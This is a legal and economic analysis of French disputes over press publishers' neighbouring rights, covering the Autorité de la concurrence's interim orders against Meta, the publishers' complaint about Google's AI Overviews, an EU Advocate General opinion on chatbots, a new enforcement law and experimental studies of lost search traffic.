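Meta argued that the relevant market was the online distribution of news, in which it plays a small part compared with search engines and newspapers' own sites. The Autorité instead chose the market on which Meta shows press content to users, just as it had chosen general search for Google in 2020. For Meta, this was personal social networks in the European Economic Area, including hybrid services such as TikTok and Snapchat.

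Facebook and Instagram together had between 65% and 75% of this market's users from 2022 to 2024. TikTok had 15% to 25% and Snapchat 10% to 15%. Someone who uses both Facebook and Instagram counts twice in these figures, which probably overstates Meta's share. The Autorité acknowledged that audiences overlap but considered their size the best measure of market power, because a network becomes more useful to people and advertisers as it grows. It concluded that Meta was likely to be dominant.

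### The two suspected abuses

The Autorité suspected Meta of imposing unfair terms and of getting round the 2019 act.

It is less obvious that Meta imposed its terms than that Google did in 2020, because French publishers had accepted Google's free licence, whereas the Alliance rejected all four of Meta's offers. The Autorité pointed out that Meta alone had designed the experiment, chosen the multipliers and decided to close Facebook News. It made a more convincing point in discussing the harm, which was that Meta kept showing the articles after the agreement expired, so a publisher that refused its price was paid nothing.

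The Autorité considered the terms potentially unfair because Meta had withheld information, used a method that was hard to understand and excluded most uses of press content from the talks. It also objected that the first offer was 70% to 80% below the annual total under the 2021 agreement.

Meta attributed the fall to the closure of Facebook News, which it said had been unprofitable for both sides. This is its best argument about the amount, since a company that stops using articles in one product has a reason to pay less. The Autorité left the question to the full investigation, but it suspected that splitting the money between the two licences might have been part of the abuse. If Meta had put much of the payment for the neighbouring right into the contract for a product it could close at will, it could later cut the payment without using less press content elsewhere.

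On the second suspected abuse, Meta argued that getting round a law requires "flagrant" manipulation of it in bad faith. The Autorité did not require this. The act required Meta to provide information, which it had provided late, incompletely or not at all. Meta had also left publishers' photographs and videos out of its calculations, although the act expressly mentions them.

The Autorité drew support from the EU Court of Justice's judgment of 12 May 2026 in Meta's challenge to Italian rules on paying publishers. The court had accepted that platforms could be required to disclose data because only they have the information needed to value the use of press content. The Alliance welcomed the judgment the next day in a statement reproduced by Boero, and stressed that the right applies to all online service providers.

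Meta called the case an ordinary commercial disagreement. The Autorité replied that the parties disagreed about how to conduct the negotiation as well as about the price, and that the act gives Meta duties an ordinary buyer does not have. It did not consider DVP's claim that Meta had discriminated by valuing all types of publication the same way.

### Which services belong in the talks

Meta was willing to pay for only one use of press content, the previews that appear when ordinary users post links to articles on Facebook. It gave different reasons for excluding the rest:

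- When publishers post their own articles on Facebook, they accept terms of service that give Meta a free worldwide licence.
- On its other services, Meta says, links to news appear as plain blue links, which the neighbouring right does not cover.

The Autorité did not think it reasonable to exclude all these uses in principle. Publishers have to accept the terms of service to use Facebook, so on Meta's reading a publisher would give up its right to payment by opening a page. The Paris court of appeal had taken a similar view in September 2025, in a case about the social network X. Meta's argument about plain links has more support in the act, which exempts hyperlinks. The Autorité did not examine what each service displays. It ordered Meta to negotiate over all services that reuse protected content, and left the exact scope of the right to its final decision.

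The Autorité says little about AI. Its description of Meta mentions Meta AI, a conversational assistant that the company brought to Europe in 2025 and built into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It also lists publishers that have licensed news to the assistant, including Reuters, the Le Monde group and, in March 2026, Le Figaro. Marc Feuillée's own company was therefore selling content to Meta for AI use while the Alliance's complaint was pending. The deals show that publishers can charge for AI uses of news, but Meta chose which publishers to deal with.

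The Autorité does not mention Meta AI in its analysis of the abuses or in its orders. The order to negotiate covers Meta AI only if it reuses protected content, a question the Autorité had already left open for Bard. The Alliance therefore cannot cite the Meta decision as a ruling that publishers must be paid for AI answers.

### Why the Autorité found the harm serious and immediate

The Autorité found that the lack of payment harmed publishers. It repeated its 2020 view that preventing publishers from properly obtaining value for their content is serious harm in itself. The harm was also immediate because, although the neighbouring right dated from 2019, the absence of any payment since February 2025 was new.

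Meta said it was not responsible for the crisis in the press and sent publishers few readers. In the DVP case, the Autorité pointed to members that had announced restructurings or entered insolvency proceedings since Meta stopped paying. These cases are weak evidence that Meta caused the members' difficulties. The magazine Le Point announced its job cuts in April 2025, less than four months after the payments ended, so its difficulties must have begun earlier. But Meta only had to be contributing to the damage, and losing regular income clearly made the members' finances worse.

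The Autorité answered that sending few readers makes the harm worse, and this answer is more relevant to Google. It wrote that Meta, unlike a search engine, designs its services to keep users on its own platforms, and that Parliament created the neighbouring right to correct this situation. A search engine that answers questions on its own page becomes more like Meta in this respect. The Alliance can use this reasoning against AI Overviews if it can show that the summaries keep readers from clicking.

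### What Meta has to do

The Autorité gave Meta four orders in the Alliance's case and the same four in DVP's. It can lift them before its final decision, for example if Parliament changes the law on the neighbouring right.

First, Meta must negotiate in good faith on transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Any agreement must cover the period since the old one expired, from 1 February 2025 for the Alliance and 1 January 2025 for DVP. Meta therefore cannot save money by prolonging the talks, although publishers still have to wait to be paid.

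Second, Meta had 15 days from formal notification of the decision to provide:

- the total revenue and advertising revenue in France of each of its social networks that shows press content, for 2024 and 2025
- monthly figures for the previous two years on how often each service displayed the publishers' content, how many people saw it, and how many clicked or reacted
- the same figures for all content on its services, so that publishers can work out their share
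- a description of the data it collects about users when it shows them press content, and what it does with that data
- its rules for displaying press content, and how they have changed since 2019

Meta must also answer further relevant requests within 15 days. It had objected that the Alliance was requesting too much and that some of the data might be trade secrets. The Autorité extended the confidentiality terms of the 2021 agreement to the new data so that the parties would not spend months negotiating new terms. The list is meant to let the Alliance develop its own calculation method and compare it with Meta's.

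Third, Meta must not make the display of the publishers' content worse during the talks. This covers the content's appearance, visibility and ranking. The Autorité de la concurrence wrote in its English announcement that Meta must "refrain from altering" the display, but the order only forbids making it worse. Meta may still improve its services if this does not harm publishers, as the appeal court allowed Google to do in 2020. Meta argued that the order would stop it from adapting its algorithms to users' tastes and competing with other platforms. The Autorité answered that Meta had not shown how leaving press content no worse off would harm it. This answer seems incomplete, because a ranking algorithm cannot promote one kind of post without demoting another.

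Fourth, Meta had to report on its compliance within four weeks and must do so every month after that.

### The appeals

Comte (2026), in *Meta appeals French antitrust orders to negotiate neighboring rights*, reported on 7 August, four days before the Alliance complained about Google, that Meta had appealed against both decisions and that a hearing was planned for 17 September. The Paris court of appeal dismissed the appeals on 29 October, according to Reuters' *Meta loses appeals against interim measures imposed by French regulators* (2026). The court said in a statement that Meta's methods for calculating what it owed publishers might be an abuse of a dominant position.

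Gide (2026), the law firm that represented DVP, summarises the court's reasons in that case. The court held that competition law applies even though the neighbouring right has its own rules. It found that Meta's opaque methods and incomplete information could lead to payments with little connection to the actual use of press content, and that Meta's conduct was the direct and certain cause of publishers' inability to assess what they were owed. It held that all the orders were proportionate. Meta must pay €40,000 towards DVP's legal costs. The summary comes from the winning side, but its account of the outcome matches the court's statement.

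The ruling on competition law makes it harder for Google to argue that disputes about the neighbouring right belong only in the civil courts. However, the court ruled three weeks before Parliament gave Arcom the power to set payments, so it did not consider how the two procedures would interact.

There is little public evidence of Meta's compliance. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the company was considering its next steps but would "continue to comply with the interim measures and negotiate in good faith". The monthly reports to the Autorité are not public, and neither side has announced a new agreement.

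### How far Google's position matches Meta's

| Feature | Meta | Google | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Likely dominant in personal social networks | Likely dominant in general search, according to the Autorité in 2020 | Yes |
| Agreement with publishers | Expired in January 2025, with no payment since | Existing licences, which Google has offered to update | No |
| Binding commitments | None | In force until July 2027 | No |
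| Disputed use | Previews, photographs and videos in posts by users and publishers | Summaries written by a language model from several sources | No |
| Data on use | Withheld, late or incomplete | Provided for older services, but without separate click figures for AI answers | Partly |
| Traffic to publishers | Small | The largest outside source for many titles | No |
| Way to refuse | Publishers can stop posting, but users can still share their links | An opt-out from AI answers, at least for sites that have access to it | Partly |

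The difference in payments would matter most if the Alliance asked for interim measures. Meta was paying nothing, so the harm was easy to identify. Google is still paying many publishers and says it has adjusted its method to include AI answers. The Alliance would have to argue that publishers are harmed by losing the chance to negotiate a separate price, an argument the Autorité accepted in 2020, or by losing readers.

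However the Alliance frames its request, it faces the problem that an AI Overview may contain none of a newspaper's words. A Facebook preview reproduces the newspaper's headline and photograph, so Meta and the publishers were arguing about which displays the right covers and who had authorised them. The Meta decision still helps the Alliance somewhat, because the Autorité ordered talks on all services before settling exactly what the right covers. It could do the same for AI Overviews, but it would need at least a plausible case that they reuse protected content.

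Imposing similar orders on Google would also bring the Alliance less than it might expect, because Google's 2022 commitments already impose similar duties, with a deadline for basic data about as short as Meta's. The Alliance would gain mainly if the Autorité stated that these duties apply to AI answers and specified what data about those answers Google must provide.

An order on display like the one against Meta could disappoint publishers. It would protect the display in force on the day of the decision, and Google had already launched AI Overviews by the time the Alliance complained, so the Autorité would be preserving a results page with the summaries at the top. To restore the page as it was before 22 July, the Autorité would have to order a return to the previous situation. The law allows this, but the Autorité did not do it in Meta's case.

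## Whether press rights and the 2022 commitments cover AI summaries

The Meta decision leaves open whether the neighbouring right covers AI summaries, and the Alliance's public case against Google depends partly on the answer. That case comes down to four premises:

1. An AI summary of the news uses press publications in the legal sense.
2. Google needs prior authorisation for that use and has to pay for it.
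3. The 2022 commitments oblige Google to negotiate over it in good faith.
4. Google launched the summaries before negotiating, so it broke the commitments.

The claim that Google disregarded the 2019 act rests on premises 1 and 2. The claim about the 2022 commitments also rests on premises 3 and 4, but the Alliance may be able to prove some breach of those commitments even if the neighbouring right covers few summaries.

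### Premise 1: an AI summary uses press publications

Google's best objection is that a summary neither reproduces a press publication nor communicates it to the public, because the model writes new sentences and nobody owns the news. PPC Land notes that no French court or regulator had ruled on this when the Alliance complained. But the question has reached the EU Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google* (case C-250/25), the court's first case on generative AI.

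The Court has not ruled yet. Advocate General Szpunar advised it on 3 November how to decide (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). An Advocate General is an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges, though the Court often follows them.

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, sued Google over answers that the chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, gave between June 2023 and May 2024. At the hearing in March 2026 it also complained about AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Szpunar's advice is about the chatbot, but much of his reasoning concerns grounding, which the search features also use.

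Szpunar considers grounding an "online use" of press publications, which is what Article 15 of the copyright directive regulates. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had urged the Court to be cautious in this case. His view helps the Alliance, but he does not think that every such use needs permission. In his opinion the right protects the way an article is written, as a means of protecting the publisher's investment, and gives nobody a monopoly on the news itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion, describes two situations in which a chatbot may infringe the reproduction right:

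- It reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall or a block on scraping.
- Its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

A chatbot generally also infringes the separate right of making available to the public if the article's expression is recognisable to this extent in answer after answer.

#### One article and three summaries

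Suppose a regional daily publishes an 800-word article about a swimming pool on its free website. It begins: "For eleven winters the town hall knew that the roof was rotting, and for eleven winters it sent a man up with a bucket." The reporter has obtained an engineer's report from 2015, which put the cost of repairs at €240,000. They would now cost €3.1 million, and the pool will close on 1 September. A reader asks Google why the pool is closing, and Google might show one of these answers:

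- A copied sentence: the answer says that the roof is unsafe and then quotes the line about the bucket word for word.
- A close paraphrase: in 200 words, the answer goes through the article in the reporter's order and keeps the man with the bucket, but changes most of the wording.
- Bare facts: "The pool will close on 1 September because its roof is unsafe. A 2015 report put repairs at €240,000. They would now cost €3.1 million."

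The copied sentence reproduces part of the article, so Google would rely on the exception for "very short extracts". Neither the directive nor the French act sets a word limit. French law withdraws the exception when an extract replaces reading the article, but a sentence about a bucket leaves out the engineer's report and the cost. Google would probably win on this answer. It would also have a good defence under Szpunar's test, since the reader would still need the original.

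The Alliance has a much better case against the close paraphrase. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar does not accept that paraphrasing puts an answer beyond the law. Anyone who knew the article would recognise it in the paraphrase, and a reader who had seen only the paraphrase would have little reason to open the article. The exception for very short extracts is also hard to apply to a 200-word retelling of a whole article. Google may therefore be safer quoting one sentence exactly than paraphrasing the whole article.

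The facts alone would satisfy most people who wanted to know why the pool is closing, and repeating them copies none of the reporter's expression. The Alliance might point to the French wording about extracts that spare the reader the article. But that wording limits an exception that matters only if something protected has been reproduced, and it does not make facts protected content. The reporter's real achievement was finding the engineer's report, yet a search engine or a rival newspaper can repeat the facts in it without paying.

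Many AI Overviews probably contain little more than bare facts, because Google combines several pages. If three local papers cover the pool and the model blends their accounts, the overview is likely to keep little of any one reporter's phrasing. An overview based on a single exclusive article is more likely to paraphrase it closely, and publishers most want to protect their exclusives.

#### Copies made before the answer

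The Alliance could reply that grounding involves copying the article before the model writes anything. Szpunar accepts that grounding may involve such technical copies, and that whether they are legally relevant or freely permitted depends on the circumstances. The pool article is free to read, so his two situations suggest that the copies would matter only if the answer reused the reporter's expression.

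The result could be different for an article behind a paywall, because even a factual answer can be a problem if the article was accessed unlawfully. But a newspaper that lets Google's crawler read its subscriber articles so that they appear in Search would have trouble arguing that Google bypassed the paywall, though it could argue that it opened the articles only for indexing.

#### The Hungarian example

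Szpunar's view of the Gemini summary in the case shows how demanding his test is. A user had asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the dispute concerned text "partially identical" to the publisher's. But Gemini's summary also described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article. Rijo reports that Szpunar thought the summary did not appear to infringe.

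A chatbot that makes things up may therefore carry less legal risk under press law than one that follows its source faithfully. One screenshot would not show how often Google's overviews come close to the publishers' wording. The Alliance would need many French overviews, each set beside the articles Google used, and no such collection is public.

The Alliance would also have to deal with Google's precautions. Szpunar would hold a provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has failed to take credible and effective measures against that use. He thought Google seemed to have taken appropriate measures with Gemini. The Alliance could answer that an AI Overview exists to summarise web pages, so reuse is more central to it than to a general chatbot. But on Szpunar's view, a summary of facts is still lawful.

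On 28 May 2026 a German court, the Munich Regional Court I, ruled in a defamation case that AI Overviews are Google's own statements, so the legal protection for hosts of other people's content does not apply. If the ruling is right, any copying in an overview is Google's own act. But the court reasoned that Google was using its own words instead of passing on someone else's, and Google could use the same reasoning to deny that it reproduces press content.

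#### Text and data mining

Google has another defence in EU law's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find things like patterns and trends. Article 4 of the directive allows copying of lawfully accessible works, including press publications, for this purpose without permission or payment. Google relied on this exception and the one for temporary copies in the Hungarian case, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*.

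Szpunar thinks the Court should not answer the questions about training. Nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he does not regard training as an online use of a press publication. For completeness he adds that the mining exception generally permits it, on two conditions, which are summarised by Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*:

- The developer must have lawful access, so it may not take articles from pirate sites or get round technical protection.
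- The rightsholder must not have opted out in a machine-readable way. Szpunar names robots.txt and Google-Extended as suitable means, and thinks that terms of use might be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand them.

In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, an article funded by Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) go further and argue that training itself is not reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix the text. Szpunar instead treats training as involving reproduction, which the exception permits. Under Szpunar's view, publishers can opt out of the exception and sell permission to train, which they could not do if training fell outside their right altogether.

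The exception is less useful to Google for AI Overviews because it covers copies made for analysis, not the display of a reporter's expression to the public. It might cover the copy that the software makes while preparing an answer that gives only facts, unless the publisher has opted out.

If a publisher does not opt out, the training exception applies and Google may train on its articles. French newspapers that want to charge for training therefore have to opt out first. They should not need to do so before asking for payment when an answer reuses their expression, as in a close paraphrase, because Szpunar rejects Google's argument that leaving an article open to everyone amounts to consent.

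On Szpunar's approach, premise 1 is true of only some AI summaries, so it does not support a claim by the Alliance to payment for every summary. Google would still find a blanket refusal to pay hard to defend, though it has not refused.

### Premise 2: Google needs authorisation and has to pay

The Alliance relies heavily on the word "prior", and the EU Court's recent case law broadly supports it. On 12 May 2026 the Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, ruled in *Meta v AGCOM* (C-797/23). Meta had challenged Italy's version of the press publishers' right, under which the communications regulator, AGCOM, helps determine fair compensation. The Court held, with some caveats, that the Italian model may be compatible with EU law (Rosati, 2026, *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*).

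Szpunar drew on the judgment on 19 November, in an opinion on a similar Belgian law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) summarises what he thinks a national system must respect:

- The publisher can refuse the use of its publication or allow it for free.
- Both sides remain free not to conclude a contract.
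- The platform has to disclose only the data needed to determine the payment, and the publisher must keep it confidential.

On this view, a publisher can ask a platform for payment because it can refuse permission to use its articles, but it has no claim to income from a platform that stops using them.

Szpunar also says that the right does not apply when a publisher itself posts an article on a platform, but that a platform commits a separate act, for which it needs permission, when it reuses an article the publisher has put online elsewhere. This could help Meta, which refuses to pay for articles that newspapers post on their own Facebook pages. It does not help Google, which takes articles from publishers' own sites.

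Google's first objection to premise 2 is that it needs permission only for protected content, so it owes nothing under the act for an answer that gives bare facts. This follows from the limits of premise 1, and I see no good legal reply to it. The publishers' economic reply is that such answers still take readers away from them, which is an argument for changing the law.

Google could also argue that it already had permission. Many publishers have signed licences, and a publisher without one can withdraw through the Search control. The contracts are not public, but Google offered to update them for the AI features. This suggests that the old versions did not clearly cover this use, though the update may change only how Google calculates the payment.

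Google's opt-out argument is stronger now than it was for Gemini. Szpunar rejected implied consent partly because the same Google bots collect pages for search and for the chatbot, so a site that blocks them may suffer in search results. The Search control is meant to remove that penalty, and Google could argue that a publisher who knows about it and doesn't use it has implicitly consented. But the owner of an exclusive right can normally withhold permission by doing nothing, and the EU legislature wrote an opt-out into the mining exception but not into the press publishers' right. The Alliance has the stronger argument, particularly for publishers who did not yet have access to the control on 22 July.

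### Premise 3: the commitments require talks on AI summaries

Google promised in 2022 to negotiate payment for "protected content" on its services. It can therefore object that there is nothing to negotiate when a summary contains only facts. The Autorité left this question open for Bard in 2024.

The Alliance's best reply is Google's August statement about paying for the display of protected content in its AI features, which makes it hard for Google to maintain that the features display none. Google may have meant only the headlines and previews attached to the links. Even then, it would have to negotiate over those, though the parties could still disagree about the text of the summary, which is worth much more to both.

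Another objection concerns timing. The talks exclude services launched after a publisher's request unless the publisher asks to include them. There is no public record of how many Alliance members have asked to include AI Overviews or filed a new request. This objection is mostly procedural, but it matters because the case is about compliance with a text.

#### What the Autorité has said about AI and the press

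The Autorité has considered payment for content but has not ruled that the neighbouring right covers AI answers. In its June 2024 opinion on competition in generative AI (24-A-05), it recommended a balance between fair pay for rightsholders and developers' access to the data they need.

Opinion 26-A-05, on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for users), followed on 17 July 2026, five days before Google's French launch. PPC Land reports that the Autorité found OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market, and warned about the advantages of being the default option and of having access to data. These concerns are relevant to Google's market power, and the concern about data may lead the Autorité to look closely at how Google obtains articles. But the three companies' combined share does not establish that Google is dominant, and an opinion imposes no duties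 on a company.

Since Cœuré's remark that it was looking at AI Overviews, the Autorité has not publicly taken a position on whether the commitments cover them.

### Premise 4: Google launched first and so broke the commitments

The 2022 commitments govern how Google negotiates after a publisher asks it to, and none of the seven forbids Google from launching a feature before the talks end. Google also has three months from a complete request to make an offer. If a newspaper had filed such a request on 29 June, the day of Google's letter, Google would have had until late September. The Alliance complained on 11 August, before that deadline would have passed.

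The Alliance therefore needs to show that Google negotiated improperly, and the launch date is only part of the evidence. PPC Land argues that the Autorité can assess this without first settling what the neighbouring right covers, because good faith, transparency and non-discrimination are duties about process. The Bard decision supports this argument, since the Autorité found that Google had failed to inform publishers without deciding whether it had used protected content.

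Three possible breaches would not require a ruling on the text of AI summaries:

- Google withheld figures that publishers needed. It must already tell them how often Search shows their content and how often users click, and AI Overviews are part of Search.
- Google made payment for older uses depend on accepting the AI terms. It promised to negotiate existing uses independently of its other agreements with the press.
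- Google presented its payment method as final and refused to discuss it.

The emails, draft contracts and requests for data would settle most of this. The most promising point seems to be the lack of click figures in Google's performance report for the AI features. A publisher would still have to show that it asked Google for these figures under the commitments and did not receive them.

The process argument has limits. Google told nobody that Bard used press content, but it wrote to publishers about AI Overviews three weeks before the launch and agreed in principle to pay them. Google also did not contest the Bard finding, but this time it could argue that it has no duty to negotiate over protected content until someone has identified such content. The Autorité could probably answer by pointing to the headlines and previews, or by finding it plausible that some summaries reuse publishers'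 expression.

If the Alliance won only on procedural grounds, Google would pay a fine to the state and might be ordered to resume talks or hand over data. Google could then negotiate in good faith and still offer nothing for summaries of bare facts.

#### Whether an updated licence is enough

Google may propose an amendment to an existing contract without breaking the commitments, as long as the publisher can understand the proposal, bargain over it and turn it down without losing what it already has.

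Suppose a magazine receives €50,000 a year and Google proposes €55,000 for a new licence that includes AI answers. The extra €5,000 could be the price of the AI use, or it could reflect more appearances in ordinary results, in which case Google would be getting the AI use for free. The magazine cannot tell which without a breakdown. The Autorité objected to this kind of lump sum in 2021, when Google combined payment for extracts with Showcase.

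The updated licence probably meets the duty if Google gives the magazine a separate figure and the data behind it, considers a counter-offer, and keeps paying €50,000 even if the magazine refuses. It probably does not if Google makes the old payments conditional on signing. It is unclear from public accounts which is closer to Google's offer.

#### Whether the opt-out is enough

An opt-out cannot replace the offer that the commitments require Google to make to publishers, because it only lets them refuse. It could still help Google show that publishers were free to do so.

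The Alliance replies that publishers who refuse become less visible. Google can fairly answthat a publisher cannot withdraw from AI answers and still have its links appear in them. But even after a publisher withdraws, Google still shows an AI answer, written from other sites, above the publisher's link, and the publisher cannot avoid that disadvantage.

Szpunar is more optimistic about publishers' position. He writes that his interpretation "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026) sharply criticises this claim in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, and found no reference to any competition authority. He argues that a party's strength depends on what happens to it if talks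 fail. A publisher that blocks Google's bots may lose readers from search, while Google can base its answer on another publisher's article.

The Search control weakens the first half of this argument as it applies to AI Overviews, because a publisher can now opt out of them and keep its ordinary links. The second half still holds for most news, because one newspaper's article about a council meeting is rarely indispensable to Google, even if press articles as a whole may be. Szpunar's point therefore fits a group of publishers better than a single one.

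The opt-out therefore goes some way towards respecting a publisher's refusal, and hardly any way towards a fair negotiation.

### The new law on enforcing the neighbouring right

Publishers will soon have another place to take these disputes. The Assemblée nationale passed a bill on enforcing the neighbouring right on 26 March 2026, and the Sénat adopted an amended version on 16 June. France notified the European Commission of the bill on 19 June, starting a standstill period until 22 September, according to Satellifacts. A joint committee of deputies and senators unanimously agreed on a common text on 4 November.

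The deputies approved that text unanimously on 12 November (LCP, *Les députés votent une loi pour obliger Google et les autres géants*), and it became law later that month.

Arcom's new powers over data and payment make the right easier to enforce. But Arcom, like the Autorité, will have to decide which AI summaries use protected content, and it must do so before setting a price for them. If the price covered only close paraphrases, Arcom would need a way to count them, and only Google has the full record of its answers.

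Google may also challenge the law under the EU Court's case law. If Szpunar is right that both sides must remain free not to conclude a contract, Google must be able to decline a price that Arcom sets. For AI answers, it could easily do so by grounding them in another publisher's articles instead. The law bans reducing visibility during negotiations, so Google could not lawfully threaten to do this in the talks. After the talks end, an Arcom price might bind Google only for as long as it wants the articles.

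## How much traffic AI summaries take from publishers

To support its complaint, the Alliance cites one figure for lost traffic, 33% to 38%, which it attributes to Arcom. Lost traffic would count towards the serious and immediate harm that interim measures require, and would affect the price of a licence, but the Alliance does not need the figure to enforce the 2022 commitments.

### The figure attributed to Arcom

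Journalists have reported Arcom's estimate in incompatible ways. PPC Land, citing the Alliance's statement, says it covers European markets where the AI features were already running. Landauro reports that traffic to the publishers' own sites had fallen by this much, and Duchêne gives the range without naming any country. PPC Land's version is almost certainly right, because the features had been running in France for only 20 days when the Alliance complained, and Arcom could hardly have measured their effect there.

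None of these accounts names the Arcom document or gives its method, countries or period. Arcom and the culture ministry did commission a study that touches on the subject, PMP Strategy's *Etude sur le modèle économique de l'information en France* (2026). It puts the average loss of traffic much lower, at 10%, based on American publishers, and the maximum at 25%.

The figures 33% and 38% do appear together in data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for news sites. Visits from Google Search fell in a year by 33% at 2,756 sites worldwide and by 38% at the 797 American ones, according to Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*. Nic Newman, who used these data in a report for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, cautioned that nobody could yet say how much of the fall AI Overviews had caused.

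The same two numbers appear in the April 2026 draft of an American experiment, which found 38% fewer clicks and 33% more searches without a click. Arcom's range may come from Chartbeat or this experiment, though no public source confirms either. If it comes from Chartbeat, it is not specific to Europe and includes losses unrelated to AI. If it comes from the experiment, the 33% does not measure lost traffic. Arcom may also have made its own estimate from European data. The Autorité can ask Arcom for its method, but the figure deserves little weight until someone publishes that method.

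It is also unclear which traffic the range describes. Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven’t Hurt Its Audience So Far* reports that Louis Dreyfus, who runs the Le Monde group, understands it as a drop in visits from Google Search, not in a site's total audience.

### The randomised experiment

The effect of AI Overviews on clicks is hard to measure because Google shows them for some kinds of search more than others. Someone who types a factual question may be less likely to click than someone looking for a particular website, with or without a summary. Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University avoided this problem by removing the summaries for a random group of people. They registered the study in advance in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026) and describe it in full in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher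 Traffic* (2026).

They recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Everyone had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and to have browsed regularly on their desktop computer over the previous 20 days. The 1,065 people who qualified installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. The extension randomly put each person in one of three groups:

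- 396 people saw Google's results as usual.
- 374 people saw the results without AI Overviews, and the extension moved the ordinary links up to fill the space.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

The first two groups made 70,132 searches. Google produced an overview for about 42% of them, and the extension could detect the overview even when hiding it from the user. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the same kind of search with and without a summary.

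| Outcome | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search, where Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of these searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to outside sites per search, where Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks to outside sites per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

When Google produced an overview, showing it reduced clicks by 38% and made a search 33% more likely to end without a click. PPC Land reports that a revised version dated 17 June puts these effects at 39.8% and 34.5%, the figures publishers now usually quote. The two groups behaved almost identically when Google produced no overview, as expected if the summaries were the only difference between them.

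The headline figures apply only to the searches with an overview. Over all searches, the group that saw overviews clicked about 19% less.

Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them. People clicked 0.32 times per search when an overview appeared there, and 0.60 times when the extension hid it. Overviews lower down made no difference, although Google may place them there for different kinds of search. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 per search to 0.12, so a newspaper that ranks first for its own exclusive has more to lose than one that ranks sixth.

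People did not search measurably more to make up for the lost clicks. The group with overviews made about 98 searches per person in two weeks, compared with about 93 in the group without them. That difference is well within the margin of error, though the data also can't rule out a real change of 10% in either direction. Clicks on advertisements did not change measurably either, so on this evidence the loss fell on websites rather than on Google's advertising.

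#### Satisfaction and AI Mode

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. The groups with and without overviews gave nearly identical scores, around 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries divert traffic without measurably improving the experience.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the clicks. More than 95% of people in the two groups either noticed no change to their search page or were unsure, and a general rating after two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each of 40 searches. The result still makes it harder for Google to justify the lost traffic by arguing that users benefit greatly.

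The AI Mode group clicked even less, 0.36 times per search, and rated Google around 3 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because many people in this group uninstalled the extension or bypassed it. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode better than those who left. Each conversation also counted as one search, however many questions it contained, so they may have clicked fewer than 0.36 times per question.

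#### What the experiment can say about French newspapers

Participants were American desktop users willing to let researchers record their browsing. The study did not cover phones, where a summary fills more of the screen. It also counted clicks to all kinds of websites, and the April draft does not separate news from recipes or shopping. Overviews affected people over 37 more than younger people, and people comfortable with AI tools more than others, so a different mix of readers would give a somewhat different result. These limits do not suggest that France would see no effect, but the effect on news could be considerably larger or smaller.

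Agarwal and Sen discuss one other study designed to isolate cause and effect. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the corresponding articles in other languages when AI Overviews arrived in the United States. This method works only if nothing else changed English traffic at the same time. For example, if English speakers also took up chatbots faster than others, the estimate of Google's effect would include some of ChatGPT's. The results also may not apply to newspapers, because Wikipedia is a reference work.

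### Comparisons without random assignment

The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that sells no search tools, examined the browsing of 900 American adults in 2025. *AI Overviews en France* (mind Media, 2026) reports that these adults clicked an ordinary result on 8% of search pages with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. They ended their browsing after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of those without.

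However, Pew compared different kinds of searches. Summaries appeared for only 8% of searches of one or two words but for 53% of those with ten words or more. Many short searches are the name of a website, such as "le monde", and people who type them usually click on a result. These searches raise the click rate for pages without summaries, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much summaries reduce clicks.

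Two firms that sell search tools have also published widely quoted figures. Both have a commercial interest in the subject, since a website owner worried about AI answers is more likely to buy a tool for tracking them.

- SISTRIX analysed more than 100 million German keywords and found overviews on about 20% of them. The first ordinary result received clicks 27% of the time without an overview and 11% with one. For all ordinary results together, the figure fell from 57% to 33%. SISTRIX puts the cost to German websites at 265 million clicks a month.
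- Ahrefs compared 300,000 keywords in April 2025 and found that the first result's click-through rate was 34.5% lower when an overview appeared. It later raised this to 58%.

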